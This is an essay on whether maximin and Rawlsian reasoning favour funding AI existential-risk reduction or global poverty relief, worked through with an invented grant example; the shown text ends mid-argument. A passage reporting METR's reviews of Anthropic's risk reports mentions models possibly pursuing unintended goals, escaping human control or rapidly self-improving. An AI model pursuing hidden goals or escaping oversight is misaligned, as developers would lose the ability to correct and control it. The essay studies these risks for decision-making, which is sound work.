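# Maximin and Rawlsian reasoning in the choice between existential risk and global poverty

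## The choice between AI risk and poverty, and the rules for making it

Maximin is a rule for choosing when results are uncertain. It picks the option whose worst possible result is best. Decision theorists study it as a rule for one person's choices. Political philosophers know it mainly through John Rawls, who used similar reasoning to argue about what a society owes its poorest members. Both uses bear on a choice that some donors, foundations and governments now face between spending money to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence and spending it to relieve extreme poverty today.

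Most published comparisons of the two causes use expected utility rather than maximin. Expected utility multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Maximin has to be judged against that baseline.

### The two causes in figures

The World Bank (2026) counted more than 824 million people, or 10.1 percent of humanity, in extreme poverty in 2024, meaning that they lived on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 dollars adjusted for local prices. It expects the share to fall to 9.8 percent in 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty* page gives a figure of 811 million people for 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. Progress has slowed a great deal over the last decade, and the Bank expects the number to be higher in 2030 than it is today unless growth per person picks up.

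We understand fairly well what a donor can do about global poverty. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that last updated its estimates in November 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through incentives for vaccination and $5,500 through malaria nets. The averages cover grants from 2022 to 2024, and individual grants vary. Malaria medicine, for example, cost about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. These are health programmes in poor countries, and a family with a net can still live on less than $3 a day, but they are the usual benchmark when people compare "global poverty" with other causes.

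There is no such benchmark for AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People in the industry trade personal guesses under the name "p(doom)", but some use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others use it to mean something broader.

The guesses also depend heavily on who makes them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers reports that in 2023 the median answer was a 5 percent chance of something like human extinction, with 10 percent on one of the four versions of the question. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field of existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Half of their answers fell between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95. Most people who work on a danger for a living decided beforehand that it was large,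 so that median should be discounted, though nobody knows by how much. By contrast, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the researcher who read thousands of survey responses found worries that were mostly more immediate and social than extinction. That is compatible with a 5 percent median, because a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about something else.

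### States, outcomes and rules

In a decision table, each row is an option and each column is a state, a way the world might turn out that the chooser doesn't control. Each cell holds the outcome of taking that row's option in that column's state. Suppose a farmer has to plant millet or maize before knowing whether the rains will come, and the numbers in the cells measure how well the family does that year.

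| | Drought | Good rain |
|---|---|---|
| Millet | 4 | 5 |
| Maize | 1 | 20 |

If the chance of drought is one in five, the expected utility of millet is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8, and that of maize is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.2. A farmer who maximizes expected utility therefore plants maize. A farmer who follows maximin compares only the worst outcome for each crop, which is 4 for millet and 1 for maize, and so plants millet. This farmer would plant millet even if droughts came once in a thousand years, because maximin doesn't take probabilities into account.

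Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second-worst result, then the third-worst, and so on. It agrees with maximin on the figures in the table. But if the maize figure for drought were 4 instead of 1, both crops would have a worst result of 4. Maximin would then rank them equally, which is hard to believe when one of them does four times better in a wet year. Leximin would rank maize higher because its second-worst result is 20, compared with 5 for the other crop.

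Rawls reached similar ideas by a different argument. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of justice for their own society from behind a veil of ignorance. None of them knows whether they are rich or poor, whether they are gifted, or what they believe and want from life. Rawls called this the original position. Anyone in it might turn out to be among the worst off, so everyone has a reason to care how badly off those people are. Rawls concluded that they would adopt, among other things, the difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged group.

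An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this is a high bar, because a disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, is not existential. A nuclear war could kill billions without being an existential catastrophe. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if everyone survived.

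### The worked case

The rules are easier to compare in an invented case, where someone has $10 million and can make one of two grants. The poverty grant averts 2,000 deaths, at $5,000 each. The AI grant removes one part in 100,000 of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. Estimates of that risk run from 1 percent to 20 percent, with 10 percent in the middle. These figures are all assumed, though the $5,000 is within GiveWell's range. The risk estimates understate the real spread of opinion, since the median answer of the February 2026 group is above 20 percent.

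"One part in 100,000 of the risk" is a relative reduction: a risk of 10 percent becomes 9.9999 percent. The expected number of deaths averted is therefore

risk × 1/100,000 × 8,000,000,000 = risk × 80,000.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected deaths averted, AI grant | Deaths averted, poverty grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 2,000 |
| 2.5% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

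If only the number of deaths matters, the poverty grant has higher expected utility when the risk is below 2.5 percent, and the AI grant does when it is above. At the middle estimate, the AI grant is expected to prevent four times as many deaths as the poverty grant.

If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the AI grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it and saving 8 billion people. Otherwise the grant saves nobody. The figure of 8,000 lives saved is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the outcomes doesn't affect a comparison by expected utility, which uses only this average.

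The effect of the AI grant is the hardest figure in the case to estimate. Researchers can measure the effect of nets by comparing deaths in villages with and without them, but they can't do the same for AI safety work because they have only one planet to observe. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of this work, but estimate that $1 billion, carefully spent, would avert the catastrophe in at least 1 percent of the scenarios where it would otherwise happen. If the effect is proportional to spending, $10 million would remove one part in 10,000 of the risk, ten times the reduction stipulated in the worked case.

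Changing the AI grant's assumed effect by a factor of ten in either direction would settle the comparison for any risk between 1 and 20 percent. If the grant reduced the risk by one part in 10,000, it would prevent 8,000 expected deaths even at a risk of 1 percent, compared with 2,000 for the poverty grant. At one part in a million, it would prevent only 1,600 even if the risk were 20 percent. The public argument over p(doom) gets most of the attention, but it may matter less than how much safety a given grant buys, which hardly anyone can estimate.

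### The argument from people alive now

The worked case counts only people already born. Shulman and Thornley think those people's interests are enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes, at least by governments. They consider events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics, 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war) to derive a combined risk of at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

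They then cost a package of precautions for the United States, from disease surveillance to AI safety research, at less than $400 billion over a decade, and suppose it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations count for nothing.

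The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley defend this estimate by asking the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The estimate sounds modest and may well be right, but it is a judgement of plausibility.

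A government's cost-benefit test is also easier to pass than a comparison with a malaria charity. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by a tenth of a percentage point averts 5 million deaths worldwide in expectation, so spending $400 billion to do it costs $80,000 per death averted. Shulman and Thornley's own better guess is a cut of half a percentage point, which lowers the cost to $16,000. Both figures are far below the government's threshold of $7 million but well above the malaria charity's $5,000. Shulman and Thornley are advising governments, whose alternative is often road safety or environmental regulation. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, so that part could be much better value than the average. But a donor who could buy bednets would need a stronger argument to fund the whole package instead.

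### What future people add

Greaves and MacAskill make the stronger argument. They defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today, and they use bednets as the benchmark that longtermist spending must beat. At $4,000 a life, $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives.

For AI, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" starts from a deliberately low 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century. If $1 billion removes 1 percent of that risk, the chance falls by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. The paper multiplies this reduction by the number of people who might live in the future. Its main estimate of that number is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious machines. Its low estimate is 10¹⁸, and its "restricted" estimate is 10¹⁴, which corresponds to ten billion people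 per century on Earth for a million years. Each $100 is then worth a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one. Even 100 lives is 4,000 times what $100 spent on bed nets achieves.

Counting future lives also strengthens the argument for the AI grant in the worked case. At a risk of 10 percent, the AI grant lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that is worth 100 million lives in expectation, against 2,000 for the poverty grant. The risk above which the AI grant does better falls from 2.5 percent to 0.0002 percent, far below the stipulated minimum of 1 percent. This assumes that creating a good life counts as much as saving one, which many people deny.

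Greaves and MacAskill also estimate what $100 would achieve against dangers other than AI. On their restricted estimate, which uses the smallest of their futures, tracking down the remaining large asteroids is the best-measured option but yields only 0.00003 lives, far fewer than bednets. Pandemic preparedness yields 0.02, just short of bednets, and AI yields 100. AI is therefore the only cause still open to donors that beats bednets on this estimate, and it also has the least evidence behind it.

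### Replies about risk and population

The philosopher David Thorstad grants almost all of the ethics. Future people count in full, more good lives are better, and expected value is the right standard. What he disputes is the arithmetic. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) begins with a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

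*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth, because humanity probably won't last long. If a grant cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, where *r* is the risk per century. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century, so *r* cancels and the grant is worth *fv*. A higher risk gives the grant more danger to remove but leaves less future to protect, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

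On this calculation, in the worked case with ten billion lives per century and AI as the only threat, the AI grant is worth one part in 100,000 of a century, or 100,000 lives, whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. That is still fifty times the value of the poverty grant, but at a risk of 10 percent the advantage was fifty thousand to one on the restricted estimate and far larger on the main estimate. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, the AI grant is worth more, though not much more if the risk stays high. On a model where value grows steadily, removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk is worth half of the present century.

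Thorstad sees one good way to restore the astronomical numbers, the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. He thinks the evidence for it is poor. For AI, the disagreement seems to depend mainly on this hypothesis. People who expect a single dangerous transition, after which the problem is either solved or fatal, already believe a version of it, while those who expect each century to bring new and equally dangerous machines should accept something close to the simple model.

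*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) makes two further corrections. The first is that surviving AI is worth less if something else is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. Thorstad reworks an influential estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which a biosecurity programme saves a year of life for $18 to $50. With a total existential risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

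The second correction is for birth rates, which are falling almost everywhere. If they settle at 1.66 children per woman, projections that Thorstad cites give no more than 20 to 30 billion future people in total, rather than 10¹⁴. With 30 billion future people and a risk of 10 percent, the AI grant preserves 30,000 future lives in expectation on top of the 8,000 present ones. At 1 percent, it preserves 3,000 on top of 800, still more than the poverty grant's 2,000. The AI grant therefore stays ahead across the whole range of estimates, even if humanity shrinks.

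But that sum leaves out the descendants of the children whom the poverty grant saves from malaria. Whether this omission matters in the long run depends on what happens to a population after it gains or loses some people, which Alexandrie and Eden (2023) examine using standard economic models in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* They observe that the usual case for prioritizing extinction risk assumes that the global population would at least partly recover from any lesser disaster. If so, smaller losses fade over time and only extinction is permanent.

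In the Malthusian model, the population recovers after a disaster. Natural resources limit its size, so survivors have more resources each and raise more children. In a second model, cultural norms fix the size of families. If a disaster kills half of humanity, the population permanently stays at half of what it would have been. In a third model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents weigh children against other uses of their time and money. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes time spent on children more expensive. Parents can then have fewer children, so the population shortfall after a large loss of life can grow.

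In the second model, saving 2,000 people out of 8 billion makes every later generation larger by the same proportion. At a risk of 10 percent, the AI grant protects the equivalent of 8,000 people out of 8 billion, and the same proportion of every later generation. Counting the future multiplies the benefits of both grants by the same enormous number, so the ratio between them stays at four to one and the break-even risk goes back to 2.5 percent.

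In the Barro-Becker model, nets alone might not have this lasting effect, because extra people without extra capital lower wages, which changes how many children people have. Alexandrie and Eden therefore propose also giving each person saved a share of capital, at a total cost of about $45,000 per person. Ten million dollars would then save about 220 lives, and the AI grant would be the better choice once the risk exceeded about 0.3 percent. No charity offers this combination, and Alexandrie and Eden use it only to show that reducing extinction risk has at least one possible rival. Of the three models, only the Malthusian one has population reliably recovering, and economists mostly consider it out of date for modern societies, though it could apply again if limits of energy or land constrained AI-driven growth.

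## Checking whether maximin suits the choice

The usual comparisons of AI safety with bednets depend on a probability that somebody estimated from little evidence. Maximin doesn't need a probability, so it appeals to anyone who distrusts p(doom) figures. But Rawls never recommended maximin for choices in general. In *A Theory of Justice* he called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, which he specified.

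### Rawls's three conditions

Maximin is plausible, on Rawls's account, when three things are true:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very unreliably.
- The chooser cares little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The farmer choosing between millet and maize shows why each condition matters. If the farmer knows that droughts come one year in five, planting millet ignores that knowledge. If the extra maize would pay for a child's schooling, the farmer has a reason to want it. If the poor maize harvest in a drought means a few hungry months rather than starvation, the family can survive and plant maize again. Millet is clearly the right crop for a farmer who has no idea how often the rains fail, who has little use for more than millet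 yields in a drought, and whose family would starve if a drought hit the maize.

Rawls thought the conditions worked best together and argued that the original position meets all of them. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, but a donor can use the conditions without settling that dispute.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions for using maximin to the precautionary principle in a 2006 paper. Under the principle, which has many versions, people should guard against serious threats before anyone knows how likely they are. Critics complain that it forbids almost everything. Gardiner responded by restricting it to cases that meet Rawls's conditions, and he called the result the Rawlsian core precautionary principle.

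In Gardiner's example, the first option either pays $100 or gets the chooser shot, and the second either pays $50 or brings a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors the second, and almost anyone who had no idea how likely the shooting was would choose it too, since an extra $50 is hardly worth the risk of being shot. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) adds probabilities to the example. If the first option is 99.99999 percent likely to pay $100, and the second is 99.99999 percent likely to bring the slap, the first may be the better choice.

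Gardiner also added a requirement that the threat be realistic. Without it, anyone who could imagine a disaster could demand precautions against it. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that this is one of the few points on which scholars of the precautionary principle agree. Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable odds, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can bear the cost of stabilizing emissions. He thought genetically modified crops met them too, an example that Sunstein considers badly out of date. That example shows how easily the conditions can seem to hold for an unfamiliar technology.

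*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) points out a problem with the realism requirement. To decide whether a threat is realistic enough, we need some idea of its probability, and once we have one we might as well use it in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best reply is that a rough lower bound is enough to judge realism, because we can be confident that a danger's probability is above one in a thousand and still have no idea whether it is 1 percent or 20 percent.

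Others doubt that any single principle can capture what caution requires. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) raises a logical difficulty. Suppose a precautionary rule rejects whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe, and accepts both if the chances are equal. If two farm programmes carry the same chance of catastrophe but one is more likely to leave the farmers prosperous, the rule accepts both, although one is plainly better. A defender could let the farmers' prospects break the tie, but Stewart proves that a version of the rule without the clause about ties also conflicts with standard principles of choice. The proofs don't need precise probabilities, so appealing to deep uncertainty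 doesn't avoid them.

### Sunstein's objections and the replies to them

In what economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin in such situations, starting with the weakest.

The first objection is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, they obviously should, and they don't need a theory to see that. Real precautions cost more. Cutting emissions as fast as maximin seems to require would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. The best reply comes from Sunstein's own position: people can weigh a precaution roughly without any probabilities, by asking how much worse the worst case is and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option ranges from −5 to 10 and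 another from −6 to 15. Maximin favors the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, and silly if it is a minor inconvenience and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. The rule isn't trivial in the many cases where a precaution is neither free nor ruinous.

Economists have more often objected that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Someone following maximin would reject the drug, which can't be right. Sunstein replies that the probability is given in examples like this, while maximin is meant for cases where nobody can give one. His reply works when the odds are completely unknown but is much weaker when people know the range. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02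 and 0.05 percent, following maximin no matter what is given up does look like extreme risk aversion.

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins agrees, at least for policymakers, who can't avoid choosing because doing nothing about a danger is also a bet. Another argument is that people whose bets don't fit the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds.

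Sunstein seems right here, and the worked case gives another reason. On its stipulated figures, if a donor who cares only about the number of deaths makes the AI grant, that shows only that the donor believes the risk is above 2.5 percent. The donor might put it at 3 percent or 90 percent, and it would take many more choices, all of them consistent, to work out the number. Phillips-Robins is still right that giving up on estimates doesn't remove human bias, since a chooser who follows maximin has to judge which worst cases to take seriously.

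Sunstein thinks the strongest objection to maximin is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually say at least that a risk is above 1 percent and below 5, which he calls bounded uncertainty. He replies that rare cases do occur and that we are living with some of them. That justifies maximin for a few problems, but anyone who wants to use it has to show that their problem is one of them.

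### Break-even analysis and the four cases for maximin

If the uncertainty has bounds, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth its cost even though nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall, because even the lowest figure exceeds $100 million.

The worked case is harder because the stipulated range of risk, from 1 to 20 percent, includes the break-even point of 2.5 percent. Even so, the donor now only has to decide whether the risk is above 2.5 percent, which is simpler than choosing between 8 and 14 percent.

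The donor can do the same for the effect of the grant. At a risk of 1 percent, the AI grant matches the poverty grant if it removes one part in 40,000 of the risk. At 10 percent it needs to remove one part in 400,000, and at 20 percent one part in 800,000. The stipulated effect is one part in 100,000. A donor who could defend an effect of one part in 40,000 could fund AI safety without settling the argument about p(doom), because the grant would do at least as well as the poverty grant at any risk in the range.

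Break-even analysis fails when the bounds are too wide. If the harm from a technology might be anything from zero to human extinction, and the benefits anything from zero to trillions of dollars, there is no useful break-even point. Maximin looks most tempting in these cases.

In an earlier article, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He allowed four cases in which it is attractive:

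1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. They are very improbable, but so bad that preventing them is worth the cost in expected value.
3. The probabilities have a "fat tail", so that very bad outcomes are likelier than merely bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities at all.

In the first two cases a cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions, so maximin is at most a shortcut. Fat tails are a harder case, which Phillips-Robins illustrates with American share prices. They rose by 50.3 percent in their best month between 1871 and 2021. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve, the largest monthly rise in those 150 years would have been about 16 percent. People who assume a bell curve will badly underestimate extreme events, but correcting the curve improves their probability estimates without using maximin. Maximin itself changes the recommendation mainly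 when probabilities are missing, so the first question about AI is whether we can estimate the probabilities.

### Are the probabilities missing for AI?

Many numerical estimates of the risk are available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow (AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant) and 10 percent if it is rapid (AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks).

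A large part of the spread therefore comes from uncertainty about the pace of progress. New evidence on that arrives every month, so the uncertainty looks bounded, and the bounds may narrow. The two medians also fall on either side of the worked case's break-even point of 2.5 percent, though the comparison is loose because the worked case assumes a catastrophe that kills everyone.

But a survey can produce a number even when nobody has good grounds for it. A better test is what specialists conclude when they examine particular AI systems. The AI company Anthropic publishes assessments of its own models, and its *Risk Report* (2026) puts claims under headings such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "low". One limitation it lists is that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

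METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that assessment in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light because they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from.

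METR remained uncertain even after seeing extensive private data for its review of Anthropic's risk report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain.

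METR's agreement that the risk was low is good evidence that informed people can put a rough ceiling on the risk from a particular model at a particular time, but much weaker evidence about the models of 2035. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. She adds that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start improving itself very quickly.

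AI partly meets this condition. The probabilities are very unreliable rather than missing altogether, which is enough for Rawls's wording, and they are less reliable for the effect of a grant than for the risk itself. But a donor who accepts the stipulated range of 1 to 20 percent has already accepted that the uncertainty is bounded, and therefore that break-even analysis is the better tool.

### What caution about AI would give up

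How much people lose by being cautious depends on which precaution they take. A ban on advanced AI would sacrifice any benefits the technology might have brought to medicine, farming and incomes. Sunstein calls the most extreme of these possibilities "miracles" and treats them as the mirror image of worst cases, since their probability may be tiny or unknown and their value enormous. Stewart asks whether slowing AI research would help to prevent extinction or would delay much better lives for millions, though it could do both.

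Someone with a comfortable income, good doctors and a long life expectancy might care little about these gains. They already have most of what Rawls meant by a satisfactory minimum, and may reasonably refuse to gamble it for more. The argument for ignoring gains is weakest for the poorest people. A family living on less than $3 a day has no such minimum to protect. If AI would bring that family a cheap diagnosis or a better harvest, the gain isn't a luxury above the guaranteed level, and people who already have those things shouldn't treat it as one.

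Most AI safety grants, however, don't ban anything. Funding for testing models or researching how to control them needn't delay any cure. It could even prevent delays, if a serious accident would otherwise lead governments to halt useful work. The main loss from such grants is whatever else the money could have bought.

### Which outcomes are unacceptable?

Human extinction is unacceptable if anything is, but "catastrophe" often means much less than that. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. In that study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is awful, but the world has accepted larger ones. Someone who argues for maximin by pointing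 to extinction therefore can't rely on a probability that also covers financial losses.

Maximin made sense in Rawls's account partly because it secured a minimum that the chooser could live with. Gardiner's chooser could likewise escape the bullet by taking the other option. The donor in the worked case has no such escape, because the AI grant would barely lower the stipulated risk. Everyone may still die whichever grant the donor makes, so extinction is the worst result of both, and comparing worst cases gives the donor no reason to choose AI.

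Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics. Every policy open to a policymaker leaves some chance of the worst case. It is sensible to prefer the policy that makes the worst case less likely, but that means comparing probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

### The same conditions applied to poverty

The odds are much better known for poverty than for existential risk. GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life vary between countries by a factor of about two. The estimates of AI risk in the worked case vary by a factor of twenty, and that excludes uncertainty about what the grant would achieve. Aid also has less predictable effects, and Stewart repeats the worry that paying for schools and clinics might free a despotic government to spend more on its army. But the direct effect of a malaria programme is still about as well measured as anything a donor can fund.

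In this case the unacceptable outcome is certain. Children are dying of malaria now, and on the stipulated figures, a donor who passes over the poverty grant leaves 2,000 people to die whom the money would have saved. Expected utility gives these deaths full weight because they are certain, so the donor doesn't need maximin to take account of them.

It does, however, change how the conditions apply to someone choosing between the two causes. To choose AI safety on maximin grounds, the donor would have to care little about the 2,000 lives the other grant would have saved. Without that grant those people would die, which is as far below a decent minimum as anyone can fall, so saving them can't be treated as a bonus above it. This condition therefore fails, even for a donor who thinks AI is the more important cause. That donor may be right to accept the deaths for a chance of preventing a far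 larger loss, but this means weighing one grave loss against another, which requires some idea of the odds.

Sunstein describes the same mistake on a larger scale. In his example, a society faces 20 hazards with catastrophic outcomes and unknown odds, and 20 others that are extremely bad and in some cases 90 percent likely. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of the catastrophic hazards, it may have nothing left for the near-certain harms. If it kept following maximin, it could make itself poor.

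### A check before using maximin

A donor, or someone advising one, can run through these questions in a few minutes:

1. What is the worst realistic result of each option? If it is the same for all of them, maximin doesn't favour any.
2. Can anyone put bounds on the probability? If so, find the break-even point and see whether the whole range lies on one side of it.
3. What does the cautious option give up, and who goes without it? If the losers are people below a decent minimum, the loss is too serious to ignore.
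4. Could the chooser live with the worst result of the option that maximin recommends?

The choice between the two grants fails the first question and all the others. The choice of whether to connect an untested AI model to the controls of nuclear weapons would pass them. Nobody can say how likely the model is to misfire, and keeping it disconnected would sacrifice very little while eliminating the risk of a disaster caused by that connection.

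When maximin doesn't fit, Phillips-Robins advises starting with the numbers and then asking for a plausible explanation, in words, of how the money would reduce the danger. A donor may still want to give worse outcomes extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to do this, pessimism about unknown probabilities and greater concern for bad outcomes as such. Neither requires considering only the worst outcome.

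People who misapply the rule tend to make the same few mistakes. They speak of a grant that slightly lowers a risk as though it removed the risk. They say nobody can know the probability of catastrophe, then quote a confident figure for how much their programme reduces it. They describe the worst that could happen if the world ignores AI, but not the worst that could happen if it stops paying for malaria nets. Some use an argument that would work equally well for any imaginable disaster, such as a particle accelerator crushing the Earth into a tiny, dense sphere, which some scientists once suggested might happen.

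## Choosing between the worst outcome and the worst-off people

"Putting the worst first" can mean two things. Under outcome maximin, a donor compares the ways the world could turn out after each grant and chooses the grant whose worst result is least bad. Alternatively, a donor might choose the grant that does most for the people who have least, which is the idea behind Rawls's difference principle. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone, including the poorest, so a donor who chooses by the worst outcome need not give the poor priority.

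Economists often use one name for both ideas. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, called the difference principle "the maximin principle". Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, preferred to reserve "maximin" for the rule of choice under uncertainty, because he didn't want readers to think that his main argument for the difference principle relied on an extreme fear of risk.

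### The worked case in three states

The worked case has three possible states. Either no catastrophe happens whichever grant the donor makes, or one happens unless the donor makes the AI grant, or one happens regardless. The chances in the table assume the middle stipulated risk, 10 percent, and "the 2,000" are the people the poverty grant would save.

| | No catastrophe under either grant | Catastrophe that only the AI grant averts | Catastrophe under either grant |
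|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 90% | 0.0001% | 9.9999% |
| Poverty grant | Everyone lives on | Everyone dies, but the 2,000 live until then | Everyone dies, but the 2,000 live until then |
| AI grant | The 2,000 die, everyone else lives on | The 2,000 die, everyone else lives on | Everyone dies, and the 2,000 die sooner |

Everyone dies in the worst outcome of either grant, but with the poverty grant, 2,000 people who would otherwise have died early live until the catastrophe. Under outcome maximin, the poverty grant is therefore the better choice.

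It does so at every stipulated level of risk from 1 to 20 percent, and would even if the middle column were a thousand times more likely. The AI grant is meant to save 8 billion lives, but that happens in a state that isn't the grant's worst, so the comparison leaves it out.

The verdict also depends on timing. Suppose the catastrophe might come next week, before either grant has done anything. Both grants then have the same worst result, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin goes on to compare the second-worst results, which come from a later catastrophe, and favors the poverty grant for the same reason as before. Leximin would favor the AI grant only if every possible catastrophe came too early for the poverty grant to help anyone. In that case, the poverty grant would end in extinction with nobody helped in two of the three states, and the AI grant in only one.

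### Bostrom's argument against maximin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this kind of reasoning to reject maximin in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argued that we can't eliminate existential risk completely. Physicists can't rule out that a collapse of the vacuum began in some remote galaxy a billion years ago and will destroy the Earth without warning. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every action, so anyone who follows maximin has to choose the action that would bring the greatest benefit if extinction were imminent. Bostrom concluded that maximin would have us all "partying as if there were no tomorrow". He found this implausible and proposed a different rule, maxipok, which maximizes the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

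The poverty grant is a much more admirable use of the money than a party, but outcome maximin recommends it for the same reason, because it does some good before the end. Among poverty programmes, the rule would favour malaria medicine over primary schools, since a school takes fifteen years to produce its benefits and the medicine works this month. Anyone who cites maximin in support of poverty relief also has to accept that, if the end were close enough, the rule might rank a banquet for the donor's friends above both.

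Bostrom's argument is convincing against using maximin for every choice. It is weaker against Rawls, who wanted maximin only where it guarantees an acceptable result, because no option in Bostrom's example guarantees one. People who worry about astronomical amounts of suffering would also reject the argument's assumption that nothing is worse than extinction.

### Two ways to restore the case for AI

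The argument for the poverty grant works only because a catastrophe remains possible under both grants. Suppose another option eliminates the risk of catastrophe but leaves the 2,000 to die. Its worst outcome is 2,000 deaths, which is far better than extinction, so a donor following maximin would choose it whether the risk was 20 percent or one in a billion.

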